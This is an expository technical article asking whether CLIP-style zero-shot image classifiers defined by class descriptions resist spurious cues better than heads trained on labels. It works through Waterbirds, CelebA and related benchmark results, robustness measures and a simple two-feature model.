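# Do zero-shot classifiers defined in language generalize more safely than heads trained on labels?

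## Two ways to define a classifier, and how to measure safe generalization

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Developers have usually built classifiers from labeled examples. People label many pictures with the correct class, and an optimization procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. Around 2021, another method became practical. The developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and a model already trained on millions of captioned pictures turns the descriptions into a decision rule. Researchers call the result a zero-shot classifier because the method needs no labeled examples of the task.

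The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, and most of the direct evidence on the question concerns CLIP and related models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, dates the idea of generating a classifier from text to at least 2013 and the first zero-shot image classifier of CLIP's form to 2015.

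The two kinds of classifier can agree on familiar pictures but disagree on unfamiliar ones, such as a tissue slide from a new hospital or a gull in a car park. There is an intuitive reason to expect the language-defined classifier to hold up better. In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI conjectured that conventionally trained systems "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who has studied only past years' exam questions, and that a model never trained on a benchmark's data cannot cheat in this way. Testing this conjecture requires holding most of the classifier constant while changing where its rule comes from, and then deciding what would count as better.

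### One task, built twice

A standard test case is telling waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land.

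Both kinds of classifier start with an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its embedding. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings with the same number of entries, so we can compare a picture directly with a sentence. To do this, we first normalize each embedding by dividing it by its geometric length, which leaves only its direction. The dot product of two normalized embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

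A picture of a gull and the word "gull" end up pointing in similar directions because of contrastive pretraining. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each step computes the similarity of every picture in the batch to every text in it, and then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. Write v(i) for the normalized embedding of picture i and t(i) for that of its caption. The loss for picture i is

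−log [ exp(v(i)·t(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v(i)·t(j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A mirror-image term makes each caption pick out its picture. As Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, note, this amounts to a classification problem with one picture and as many classes as there are captions in the batch.

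Zero-shot classification reuses that skill with only two captions. The text encoder turns "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" into normalized embeddings t(water) and t(land). For a new picture with normalized embedding v, the rule is:

choose the class c for which t(c)·v is largest.

Suppose the two dot products are 0.27 and 0.24, so the classifier answers "waterbird". It computes its confidence by dividing both numbers by τ and applying the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, the scores become 27 and 24, and the probability of "waterbird" is about 95%.

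Only the source of the numbers in this rule is specific to language. If the two text embeddings are the columns of a matrix W, the class scores are Wᵀv. An ordinary neural classifier ends with the same operation, and its matrix is called the head. With two classes, the head reduces to a single direction, t(water) − t(land). The rule classifies pictures as waterbirds if their embeddings have a positive dot product with this direction, and as landbirds otherwise. The boundary is flat, and the two sentences determine its orientation. Developers often write several sentences per class and average their embeddings, which still leaves one column per class.

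A linear probe keeps the image encoder frozen and learns W from labeled photos. Training adjusts the columns of W to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. Full fine-tuning minimizes the same penalty but also updates the image encoder, which changes the embeddings. Goyal and colleagues start the head at the zero-shot weights when they fine-tune this way, so training on labels can change a rule that was first defined in language.

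| Classifier | Image encoder | Head | What the labeled photos determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Pretrained, unchanged | Text embeddings of the class sentences | Nothing |
| Linear probe | Pretrained, unchanged | Learned | The head |
| Full fine-tuning | Pretrained at the start, then changes | Learned | The head and the encoder |

The cleanest way to compare classifiers defined in language with those trained on labels is to test a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe on the same encoder, so that only the head differs. Zhang and Ré (2022) make this comparison in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*. Much of the literature instead compares zero-shot CLIP with networks trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Those networks also differ from CLIP in their pretraining data and training objective. Radford and colleagues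 acknowledge that CLIP's large and varied pretraining data, or its use of language during pretraining, might make its classifiers robust whether or not they are later fitted to labels.

### Why labels can leave the intended rule open

A spurious cue is a feature, such as water behind a bird, that predicts the label in some data but does not define the class. A mallard in a forest is still a waterbird, but a classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures correctly.

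In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Three rules therefore solve the task perfectly: go by shape, count white pixels, or check location. A person would go by shape, but the network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. New test pictures with the same positions and sizes could not have exposed the error, because all three rules classify them correctly.

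So the labels alone do not determine which rule the developer meant. The design of the network often influences which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the location shortcut. Chance may also decide which rule is learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that score equally well on held-out data of the training kind. They retrained image, language and medical systems, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found classifiers with matching test scores that behaved differently under stress tests.

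D'Amour and colleagues separate this from cases where the spurious cue does improve the score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgment, some of it perhaps based on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate rule for those data had to use them. Waterbirds has elements of both. If the two classes are equally common, a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 95/5, or 19. The rule with the highest expected accuracy on such data would then predict the class the background suggests whenever the bird itself gives weaker evidence than 19 to 1, and more labels of the same kind would not change that.

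A head built from a class description avoids this trap because the biased photos play no part in forming it. Radford and colleagues note that language can specify a visual concept directly, whereas a learner given examples must infer it from images that each contain many concepts. They found that zero-shot CLIP matched, on average over 20 datasets, a linear probe trained on the same embeddings with four labeled examples per class. But CLIP learned what the description means from captioned pictures, in which waterbirds presumably tend to appear near water. Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit cues common to its pretraining data and the test. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré found that the misleading backgrounds hurt both kinds of head, but hurt the linear probe more.

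### Distribution shift and groups

Distribution shift means that test data differ from training data. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they resemble the labeled training set in source and proportions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes data as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q(d)P(d), where P(d) is the distribution within domain d (a hospital, a camera, a region) and q(d) is that domain's share. In domain generalization, the test domains are new, as when a tumor detector trained on slides from some hospitals must work on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, the test domains also appear in training, and only their shares change.

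Waterbirds has a subpopulation shift. Its domains are groups, each a combination of a class and a spurious cue, so two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on water and land backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the bird type. Each additional binary cue doubles the number of groups, so two classes and two binary cues give eight.

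A zero-shot classifier has no labeled training set, so the term "in-distribution" applies to it only loosely. By convention, researchers use the term to mean the distribution on which the competing learned head was trained.

### Four meanings of "safer"

OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on the shifted test set. The robustness gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. The two measures can rank models differently. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%, and would call the first more robust although its OOD accuracy is lower. One weakness of the gap is that a program that guesses at random on balanced data has a gap of zero.

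Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to deal with the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere. They plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the points lay close to a line once they had rescaled both accuracies with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The line gives an expected OOD accuracy β(x) for any ID accuracy x:

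logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

and the effective robustness of a classifier f is its height above that expectation:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

A classifier on the line has zero effective robustness. Enlarging the training set without changing its distribution moves a model along the line and leaves ρ unchanged, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) emphasizes. The measure assumes that such a line exists. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong trends for many shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, but a weaker one for the tumor slides of Camelyon17, so being above the trend means less there. A model can also be well above the line and still have low OOD accuracy, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution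 Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. *SAGE* (2025), a study of how to choose better class descriptions, uses it as the primary measure of robustness to spurious cues, because a zero-shot model can do well on most samples and fail on one group. For example, a conventionally trained network of Sagawa and colleagues classified celebrity faces by hair color with 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group. For Waterbirds, the "average accuracy" that Sagawa and colleagues report weights the groups by their shares in the skewed training set, so it is closer to ID accuracy than to accuracy on the balanced test pictures.

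In an invented example, waterbird classifier A scores 70% ID and 68% OOD, and classifier B scores 85% ID and 75% OOD. The scenery matches the bird in 95% of the ID data and half of the OOD data, and both classes are equally common. Suppose that, among ordinary models, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer (w = 1 and b = −ln 2). An ordinary model with A's ID accuracy has odds of 7 to 3, which become 3.5 to 3, so it should reach 53.8% OOD. The same calculation for B gives 73.9%.

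We can also calculate each classifier's accuracy when the background misleads. A must get about 70.2% of the matching pictures and 65.8% of the mismatched ones right, while B must get about 86.1% and 63.9%. If each classifier does equally well on both kinds of bird, its accuracy on the mismatched pictures is its worst-group accuracy.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 68% | 75% | B |
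| Robustness gap | 2 points | 10 points | A |
| Effective robustness | +14.2 points | +1.1 points | A |
| Worst-group accuracy | 65.8% | 63.9% | A |

B is right more often on the shifted data, but A leads on every other measure. A's lead in the last row depends on how its errors are split between the groups. If A recognized only 48% of waterbirds on land and about 84% of landbirds on water, all its averages would stay the same, but B's worst-group accuracy would be almost 16 points higher than A's.

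Disagreements this large occur among real models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public image-text models as zero-shot classifiers. One test used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead a classifier about the type of car. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

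Measured effective robustness also depends on which test set is treated as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million image-text pairs. The YFCC models generally appeared to have more effective robustness when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the ID test came from YFCC. A model tends to look robust when the ID test is unfamiliar to it, because its low score there lowers the OOD accuracy expected of it. Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID scores at once. This matters a good deal for zero-shot classifiers, whose pretraining data are usually not the data that define "ID".

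Worst-group accuracy has a similar weakness, because it is measured on groups whose make-up is fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the make-up of the minority group changed, for instance in its mix of bird species. One method, PDE, had been slightly ahead on the original data, but its score dropped by about 34.7% in these tests.

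Whether a zero-shot classifier generalizes more safely than a learned head therefore depends on which measure the user needs. Koh and colleagues usually aim for low average error when the test domains are new, and for low error in the worst domain when a known subpopulation might suffer. A wildlife survey that wants the most correct labels from new cameras should compare OOD accuracy, and would pick B. If developers can test a system only on old data and need that score to predict its performance in the field, a small gap between ID and OOD accuracy is useful even when accuracy is lower. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers, who want to know whether a method changes the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy or just improves both in the usual way. A person whose pictures belong to the rare group needs to know worst-group accuracy, because average accuracy, ID or OOD, can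 be high even when the classifier does poorly on that group.

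## How labels teach spurious cues, and when a text label avoids them

With only two features, we can calculate exactly how much weight a trained head puts on a spurious cue and what properties a text head (the head of a zero-shot classifier) needs in order to do better.

### A case with two features

Suppose an encoder reduces each bird picture to two numbers. The core feature c measures how much the bird itself looks like a waterbird. The background cue b is +1 for water and −1 for land. The true label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the two are equally common. The core feature is informative but noisy, and y·c is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The background cue has no noise, but it agrees with the label in only 95% of the labeled pictures.

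The most accurate rule for such data adds up the evidence from both features, measured in log-odds. For the core feature, the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities is

[(c + 1)² − (c − 1)²] / 2 = 2c.

For the background, it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favor of the class that the scenery suggests. The two features are independent once we know the label, so the log-odds of "waterbird" are

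2c + 2.94b

and the best rule answers "waterbird" when this number is positive. A linear probe can represent the rule exactly. Given enough labels of this kind, minimizing cross-entropy leads to it.

Now take any head that scores pictures by 2c + wb. It classifies a picture correctly when 2yc + w is positive, if the background matches the bird, or when 2yc − w is positive, if the background misleads. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

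Φ(1 + w/2) when the background matches, and Φ(1 − w/2) when it misleads.

Increasing w raises accuracy on the matching pictures and lowers it on the misleading ones. When 95% of the pictures match, average accuracy rises until w reaches 2.94.

Suppose the text embeddings of the two class descriptions produce a head with w = 1. This head also uses the background somewhat, because of the model's pretraining data, but less than a head trained on the labels would. The table compares it with the trained head and two extreme rules.

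| Head | w | Background matches | Background misleads | Average if 95% match | Average if 5% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Text | 1 | 93% | 69% | 92% | 70% |
| Trained on labels | 2.94 | 99% | 32% | 96% | 35% |
| Background only | no core weight | 100% | 0% | 95% | 5% |

On data like the training set, the trained head is about 4 points more accurate than the text head. On the misleading pictures it is 37 points less accurate than the text head, and less accurate than random guessing. If the correlation reverses, so that most waterbirds stand on land, the trained head's average accuracy falls to 35%, while the text head still gets 70%. The text head is more accurate on average once the background matches the bird in fewer than about 86% of the test pictures.

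In the bottom row, a rule that ignores the bird is within a percentage point of the best possible average accuracy, so a developer may not notice the problem.

The text head does better than the trained head on the misleading pictures only if its background weight w is below 2.94, because its accuracy on them, Φ(1 − w/2), falls as w rises. A text head with w = 4 would get 16% of them right, half the trained head's score. Defining a class in words therefore protects against the cue only if pretraining ties the words to the cue less tightly than the labels do.

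The threshold also depends on the labels. If the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training pictures, the trained head gives the background a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). This weight equals the text head's weight of 1 when p = 73%, and it is zero when the labels are balanced (p = 50%). With balanced labels, the trained head gets 84% on every group, while the text head gets 69% where the background misleads. Mildly biased labels, with p between 50% and 73%, can therefore give a safer classifier than the text label does.

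### The comparison on frozen CLIP embeddings

Zhang and Ré ran the corresponding experiment with real pictures. They compared a text head with a linear probe on frozen embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. They also trained an ordinary adapter, a small two-layer network that transforms each image embedding before the text head scores it. The adapter learns from the same labels as the probe, with the same cross-entropy loss, but the head still comes from the class descriptions.

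The table shows the range of outcomes on four datasets, including Waterbirds, discussed earlier. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious cue. Living-17 has 17 broad animal classes, each made up of several kinds of animal, such as gibbons and gorillas in the class "ape". CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of small pictures of the same ten categories and treats each collection as a group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

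| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 60.8 / 96.0 |
| CelebA | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 36.1 / 94.2 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 70.7 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 68.8 / 86.0 |

The probe has higher average accuracy than the zero-shot classifier on all four datasets. Its worst-group accuracy is much lower on Waterbirds and CelebA, and higher on the other two. The two measures diverge most on CelebA, where training on labels raised average accuracy by almost 13 points and cut worst-group accuracy by 62.

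Group balance explains part of the reversal. On Waterbirds, the largest group within a class has 1,057 training pictures and the smallest 56. On CelebA the figures are 22,880 and 1,387. On Living-17 they are 1,076 and 1,009, and Zhang and Ré classify the dataset as balanced. (They also describe adding only 5% of the pictures from each subclass that the original benchmark held back for testing, so some kinds of animal may have been rarer than these counts suggest.)

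Balance can't be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-10.02 is also lopsided, with 4,039 pictures in its largest group within a class and 431 in its smallest, yet the probe improved its worst group. It matters more whether the feature that separates the groups also predicts the label, as the background does on Waterbirds. If each class has about the same mix of the two collections, knowing which one a picture came from doesn't help predict whether it shows a truck or a frog. In the two-feature case, such a cue would have a log-odds of zero even if one of its values were rare.

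Living-17 also differs from Waterbirds in that its groups are kinds of animal, and a gorilla is always an ape. A head that learns to recognize gorillas has learned something correct about the class, not a spurious cue. The text head has the harder task because it has to cover gibbons and gorillas with one short description. It will misclassify pictures of a subclass that lie far from the embedding of the broad class name, and labeled examples can correct that. The worst-group score on Living-17 is also a minimum over many more groups than the four in Waterbirds, which tends to lower it for any classifier.

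The adapter's results show that the damage from biased labels varies. On Waterbirds, the probe reached 7.9% accuracy on its worst group, while the adapter, trained on the same labels, reached 60.8%, well above the zero-shot classifier. On CelebA, however, the adapter fell far below zero-shot. Zhang and Ré examined the embeddings to explain the difference. They found that worst-group accuracy was higher when pictures of the same class but different groups had similar embeddings, and that ordinary adapter training could fail to bring these embeddings together on CelebA. Contrastive adapters, which Zhang and Ré train to do this, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, so the frozen embeddings contained enough information to classify the rare groups.

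The results in the zero-shot column are from 2022 and use a small encoder from CLIP's first release. The zero-shot classifier also depended on some labels, because Zhang and Ré tried several sentence templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on labeled validation pictures. The comparison is fair in that respect, since they also tuned the trained methods with group labels from the validation set, but a developer with no labeled pictures could not have chosen the template this way.

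### Why a probe can overuse the background

The probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds is far below the 32% in the two-feature case, although the background agrees with the label equally often in both. The numbers need not match, since nobody knows how clearly CLIP's embedding represents the bird. But a real probe can also rely on a cue more heavily than the odds justify.

The fitting method alone can cause this. If we fit the two-feature data by least squares instead of cross-entropy, the background weight is about 9.5 on the same scale. The head then misclassifies almost every misleading picture, while its average accuracy stays at 95%.

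*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains that cross-entropy has a version of this problem when embeddings have many entries. With enough entries, many different linear heads can fit every training label perfectly. Gradient descent, or a slight penalty on large weights, then leads toward the max-margin head, which achieves a fixed minimum score on every training example with the smallest sum of squared weights.

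That criterion favors features with numerically large values. A feature that takes the values +5 and −5 needs a weight of 0.2 to contribute one unit to the score, and the square of that weight is 0.04. A feature that takes the values +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, whose square is 25 times as large. If scenery varies more strongly across the embeddings than bird anatomy does, the head can fit the majority of pictures with smaller weights by using scenery. It can then fit the few misleading pictures through accidental details of those images, which don't help on new ones.

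Holstege and colleagues showed this on artificial data similar to the two-feature case, except that the core feature predicted the label almost perfectly by itself. Its values lay within about 0.1 of +1 or −1. The spurious feature was five times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Each of the 1,000 training examples also had up to about 2,000 entries of pure noise. Logistic regression relied on the spurious feature even though the best rule would hardly have needed it, and its accuracy dropped on test data without that correlation.

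Their remedy, whitening, transforms the embeddings before training so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. For these artificial data, their formula for the limiting max-margin head gives a typical contribution to the score of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. On Waterbirds, whitening raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without changing the labels, though the probe used an ImageNet-trained network fine-tuned on the task, not CLIP. Whitening made no statistically significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious cue, perhaps because negation does not dominate the embeddings the way scenery does.

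This part of the damage comes from how the optimizer chooses among heads that fit equally well. A developer can reduce it without knowing what the cue is, unlike the damage that follows from the odds in the data.

### Larger encoders change the result

The text head's advantage on Waterbirds reversed when Zhang and Ré tested ViT-L/14, a much larger CLIP model. The zero-shot text head got 25.7% accuracy on the worst group, while the linear probe got 65.9%. On CelebA, the text head stayed ahead, with 62.1% worst-group accuracy against the probe's 28.3%.

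In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) test a method for training robust heads and compare it with zero-shot classifiers and ordinary linear probes on the same frozen encoders. They use three of the datasets above, plus MetaShift and BAR. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the training cats are mostly indoors. In BAR, each of six actions goes with a typical place, such as climbing with a rock wall. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

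| Dataset | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, probe | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | ViT-L/14, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.2 | 7.9 | 26.5 | 65.9 |
| CelebA | 55.0 | 11.9 | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| MetaShift | 86.2 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 84.6 |
| BAR | 74.4 | 54.9 | 81.7 | 89.0 |
| Living-17 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 84.0 |

With ResNet-50, the text head beats the probe on all four datasets that have a spurious cue, but with ViT-L/14 it wins clearly only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 result is the exception. The probe also beat the text head with three encoders of intermediate size, by 62.9% to 33.6% with ResNet-101, 56.8% to 47.0% with ViT-B/32 and 66.5% to 34.0% with ViT-B/16.

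These figures are not a fully independent check. On the datasets both papers cover, Zhu and colleagues report the same probe scores as Zhang and Ré, to the decimal, but their zero-shot scores often differ greatly, most likely because they used different prompts. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, the text head gets 62.1% in one paper and 27.0% in the other, so the choice of prompts decides whether it beats the probe.

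Most of the reversal on Waterbirds comes from the probe, which gained 58 points between the two encoders. The two-feature case suggests a reason. Suppose a better encoder shows the bird more clearly, so that the variance of the core feature falls from 1 to s². The log-odds become (2/s²)c + 2.94b. To compare this with a text head, we multiply through by s²:

2c + 2.94s²b.

As the variance s² falls, the trained head's relative background weight shrinks, because stronger evidence about the bird outweighs the scenery more often. The text head's weights come from the two sentences, and the zero-shot procedure doesn't adjust them to the quality of the evidence. The trained head's background weight drops below the text head's weight of 1 when the variance is less than about 0.34. At s² = 1/4 it is 0.74, and the trained head gets 90% of the misleading pictures right, against 84% for the text head,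 although the labels are as biased as before. Real text heads also change from one encoder to the next, so this is at most part of the explanation.

The converse effect is the basis of the method that Zhu and colleagues propose. They deliberately train a biased classifier by removing from each image embedding the directions of the class names' text embeddings, and fitting a linear head to the remainder. For linear regression, they prove that the weight of the spurious feature changes from γ to

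γ′ = γ + (rₛ·rₒ)/(rₛ·rₛ).

Here rₒ is the contribution of the removed class information to the prediction and rₛ is the spurious feature, each after subtracting what the remaining core features can account for. If the two are positively correlated, as waterbirds and water are, the spurious feature partly substitutes for the removed class information and its weight rises. In a test on the Waterbirds training set, using the biased classifier's mistakes to search for pictures from the worst group found 80.4% of them, and 44.3% of the flagged pictures belonged to that group. The corresponding figures for JTT, an earlier method that uses the mistakes of an ordinarily trained network, were 78.6% and 24.1%.

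A text head can also do poorly on the worst group because its boundary between the classes is misplaced. A probe can learn from labels where to put the boundary, but the two sentences determine a text head's boundary, and one of them may lie closer than the other to pictures in general. In the two-feature case, shifting every score by an amount a toward one class lowers the worst group's accuracy to Φ(1 − (w + |a|)/2). With w = 1 and a shift of 2, that is 31%, slightly below the trained head's 32%. A text head can therefore do worse than a trained head on the worst group even when it gives little weight to the background.

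This may help reconcile the figures above with a result more favorable to text heads. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared text heads and linear classifiers on the embeddings of several CLIP models, using misleading ImageNet pictures. For each class, they measured the chance that a true example scores higher than a distractor. The distractors included 57 sets they found by looking for unexpected errors of a CLIP text head, and 50 artifacts known from earlier work on ImageNet. The text heads were more robust than the linear classifiers to spurious cues, but less robust to ambiguous class names. A badly placed decision boundary can ruin worst-group accuracy, but it does not lower their measure, which depends only on the order of the scores.

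### How quickly labels override the words

In practice a developer may have a few labeled pictures as well as a class name. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat the text head and the trained head as two ends of one estimator. They assume that the pictures of a class scatter around an unknown average embedding with variance σ², and that the class name's text embedding t is a noisy reading of the same average with variance τ². The best estimate from n labeled pictures with mean x̄ is then

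(n·x̄ + κt)/(n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The class name has the same weight in the estimate as κ extra pictures. The estimate is therefore just the text embedding when there are no labels, and the text has little effect when there are many. Bensaid and colleagues found that validation accuracy was highest with a κ of 4 or 8 for every CLIP-like model they tried. The best κ was about 1 for an image encoder to which other researchers had later attached a text encoder, using 12 million captions.

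They did not test groups with misleading cues, but we can apply their formula to the two-feature case. Labeled waterbirds have an average background of 0.9 and an average core feature of 1, so a head built from class averages alone would have a background weight of 1.8. Adding a text embedding with background weight 1, counted as four pictures, lowers the expected weight to 1.4 with four labeled pictures per class, but only to 1.64 with 16. Waterbirds has 1,113 training pictures of waterbirds, so even a text embedding counted as eight pictures would make up less than 1% of that class's estimate.

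Bensaid and colleagues also chose κ to maximize accuracy on ordinary validation pictures. When the validation pictures share a spurious cue with the labels, this undervalues the text, because the validation set also has few pictures on which the text would help.

When no strong spurious cue is involved, training on a modest number of labels seems to do little harm. Bensaid and colleagues trained a probe on frozen embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16, using 16 labeled ImageNet pictures per class and penalizing departures from the text head. Accuracy rose from 66.7% for zero-shot CLIP to 72.1% on ImageNet itself, but only from 57.2% to 58.5% on average across four shifted versions of ImageNet.

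Training on labels can also teach a model a spurious cue by changing its embeddings, even when its head is still defined by text. *StarFT* (2025) examined a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with the method of Goyal and colleagues, which uses class descriptions during training and updates the encoders. When tested on Waterbirds with text prompts, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original CLIP on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, even though it had never trained on Waterbirds labels.

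### Red skin and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues also found a learned cue in a medical classifier. They trained a linear head to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using labeled photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection and embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images. To see what the head relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of components, here 64 chosen from 30,000. Many components correspond to a recognizable visual pattern. Two of the most influential ones encoded a red or pink tint in the background, and red lowered the head's melanoma score.

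They then confirmed this by adding red coloring to the pictures. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The mean of the two fell only from about 74% to 71%, but the share of melanomas that the classifier missed doubled, from 19.5% to 40.1%. In a screening program, missed melanomas are usually the more dangerous errors.

Dreyer and colleagues showed that a head trained on these labels used the tint, but they did not test a zero-shot classifier. A text head on the same embeddings would also have had some weight along the red direction, but they did not measure it.

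Dreyer and colleagues did repair the trained head. They estimated the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to the red tint, then retrained the head after adding random amounts of that direction to the training embeddings, so that redness no longer reliably predicted the label. Reddening the pictures lowered the new head's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original head. One of the red components now counted slightly in favor of melanoma, which they consider medically valid if the redness is in the lesion rather than the surrounding skin.

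## Spurious cues that zero-shot classifiers inherit from pretraining

A text head can inherit a spurious cue from the captioned pictures used in pretraining, though it cannot pick one up from labeled photos the way the melanoma classifier picked up the red tint. People photograph mallards on ponds and camels in deserts, and their captions often name the animal but not the scenery.

### How a caption ties a word to its surroundings

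Suppose a pretraining batch contains one caption about a mallard and another about a pheasant. If most photos of mallards on the web show water, water in a picture is good evidence for the mallard caption. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning the text embedding of "mallard" partly toward the embeddings of pictures of water.

In the ideal case of unlimited data and flexible enough encoders, the loss is lowest when the similarity between a picture and a caption, divided by the temperature τ, equals the log of how many times more often the two occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. The difference between two captions' scores is then the log-odds between them. If water appears behind a fraction q of the waterbirds on the web, and land behind the same fraction of the landbirds, the background contributes ln(q/(1 − q)) to this difference. A head trained on labels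 with the same bias would give the background the same weight, so in this ideal case the text head acts like a head trained with captions as labels.

Developers can correct a probe by rebalancing the labeled photos it is trained on. Sarridis and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification has no corresponding step, so any biases from pretraining reach users directly.

*SAGE* formalizes the problem using uₛ, the scenery that a caption omits, such as the land in "a photo of a landbird". If most pretraining pictures with text representation u also contain uₛ, the model may tie uₛ to both u and the image representation v. This causes harm on test data where the usual scenery is missing, so p(uₛ|u) and p(uₛ|v) are far below 1.

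Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, proved a related result for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and a linearized loss. In their model, a picture and its caption both arise from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and variance σ². The spurious feature has mean +μ or −μ and agrees with the class in a fraction p of cases, with p close to 1. Their error bound has the same form as the error of a head that weights the core feature by 1 + σ² and the spurious feature by 2μp − 1.

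The two-feature case in the previous section used σ² = 1. At that value, the theorem applies when μ is at least 1.5, and the text head gets at most about half of the misleading pictures right if the spurious feature has little noise. With μ = 2, the limit is about 31%, close to the 32% that the head trained on biased labels gets right. The theorem shows that the contrastive loss offers no protection when the correlation is strong and the background is prominent. Because it assumes these conditions, it cannot be used to estimate how strong the correlations on the web are.

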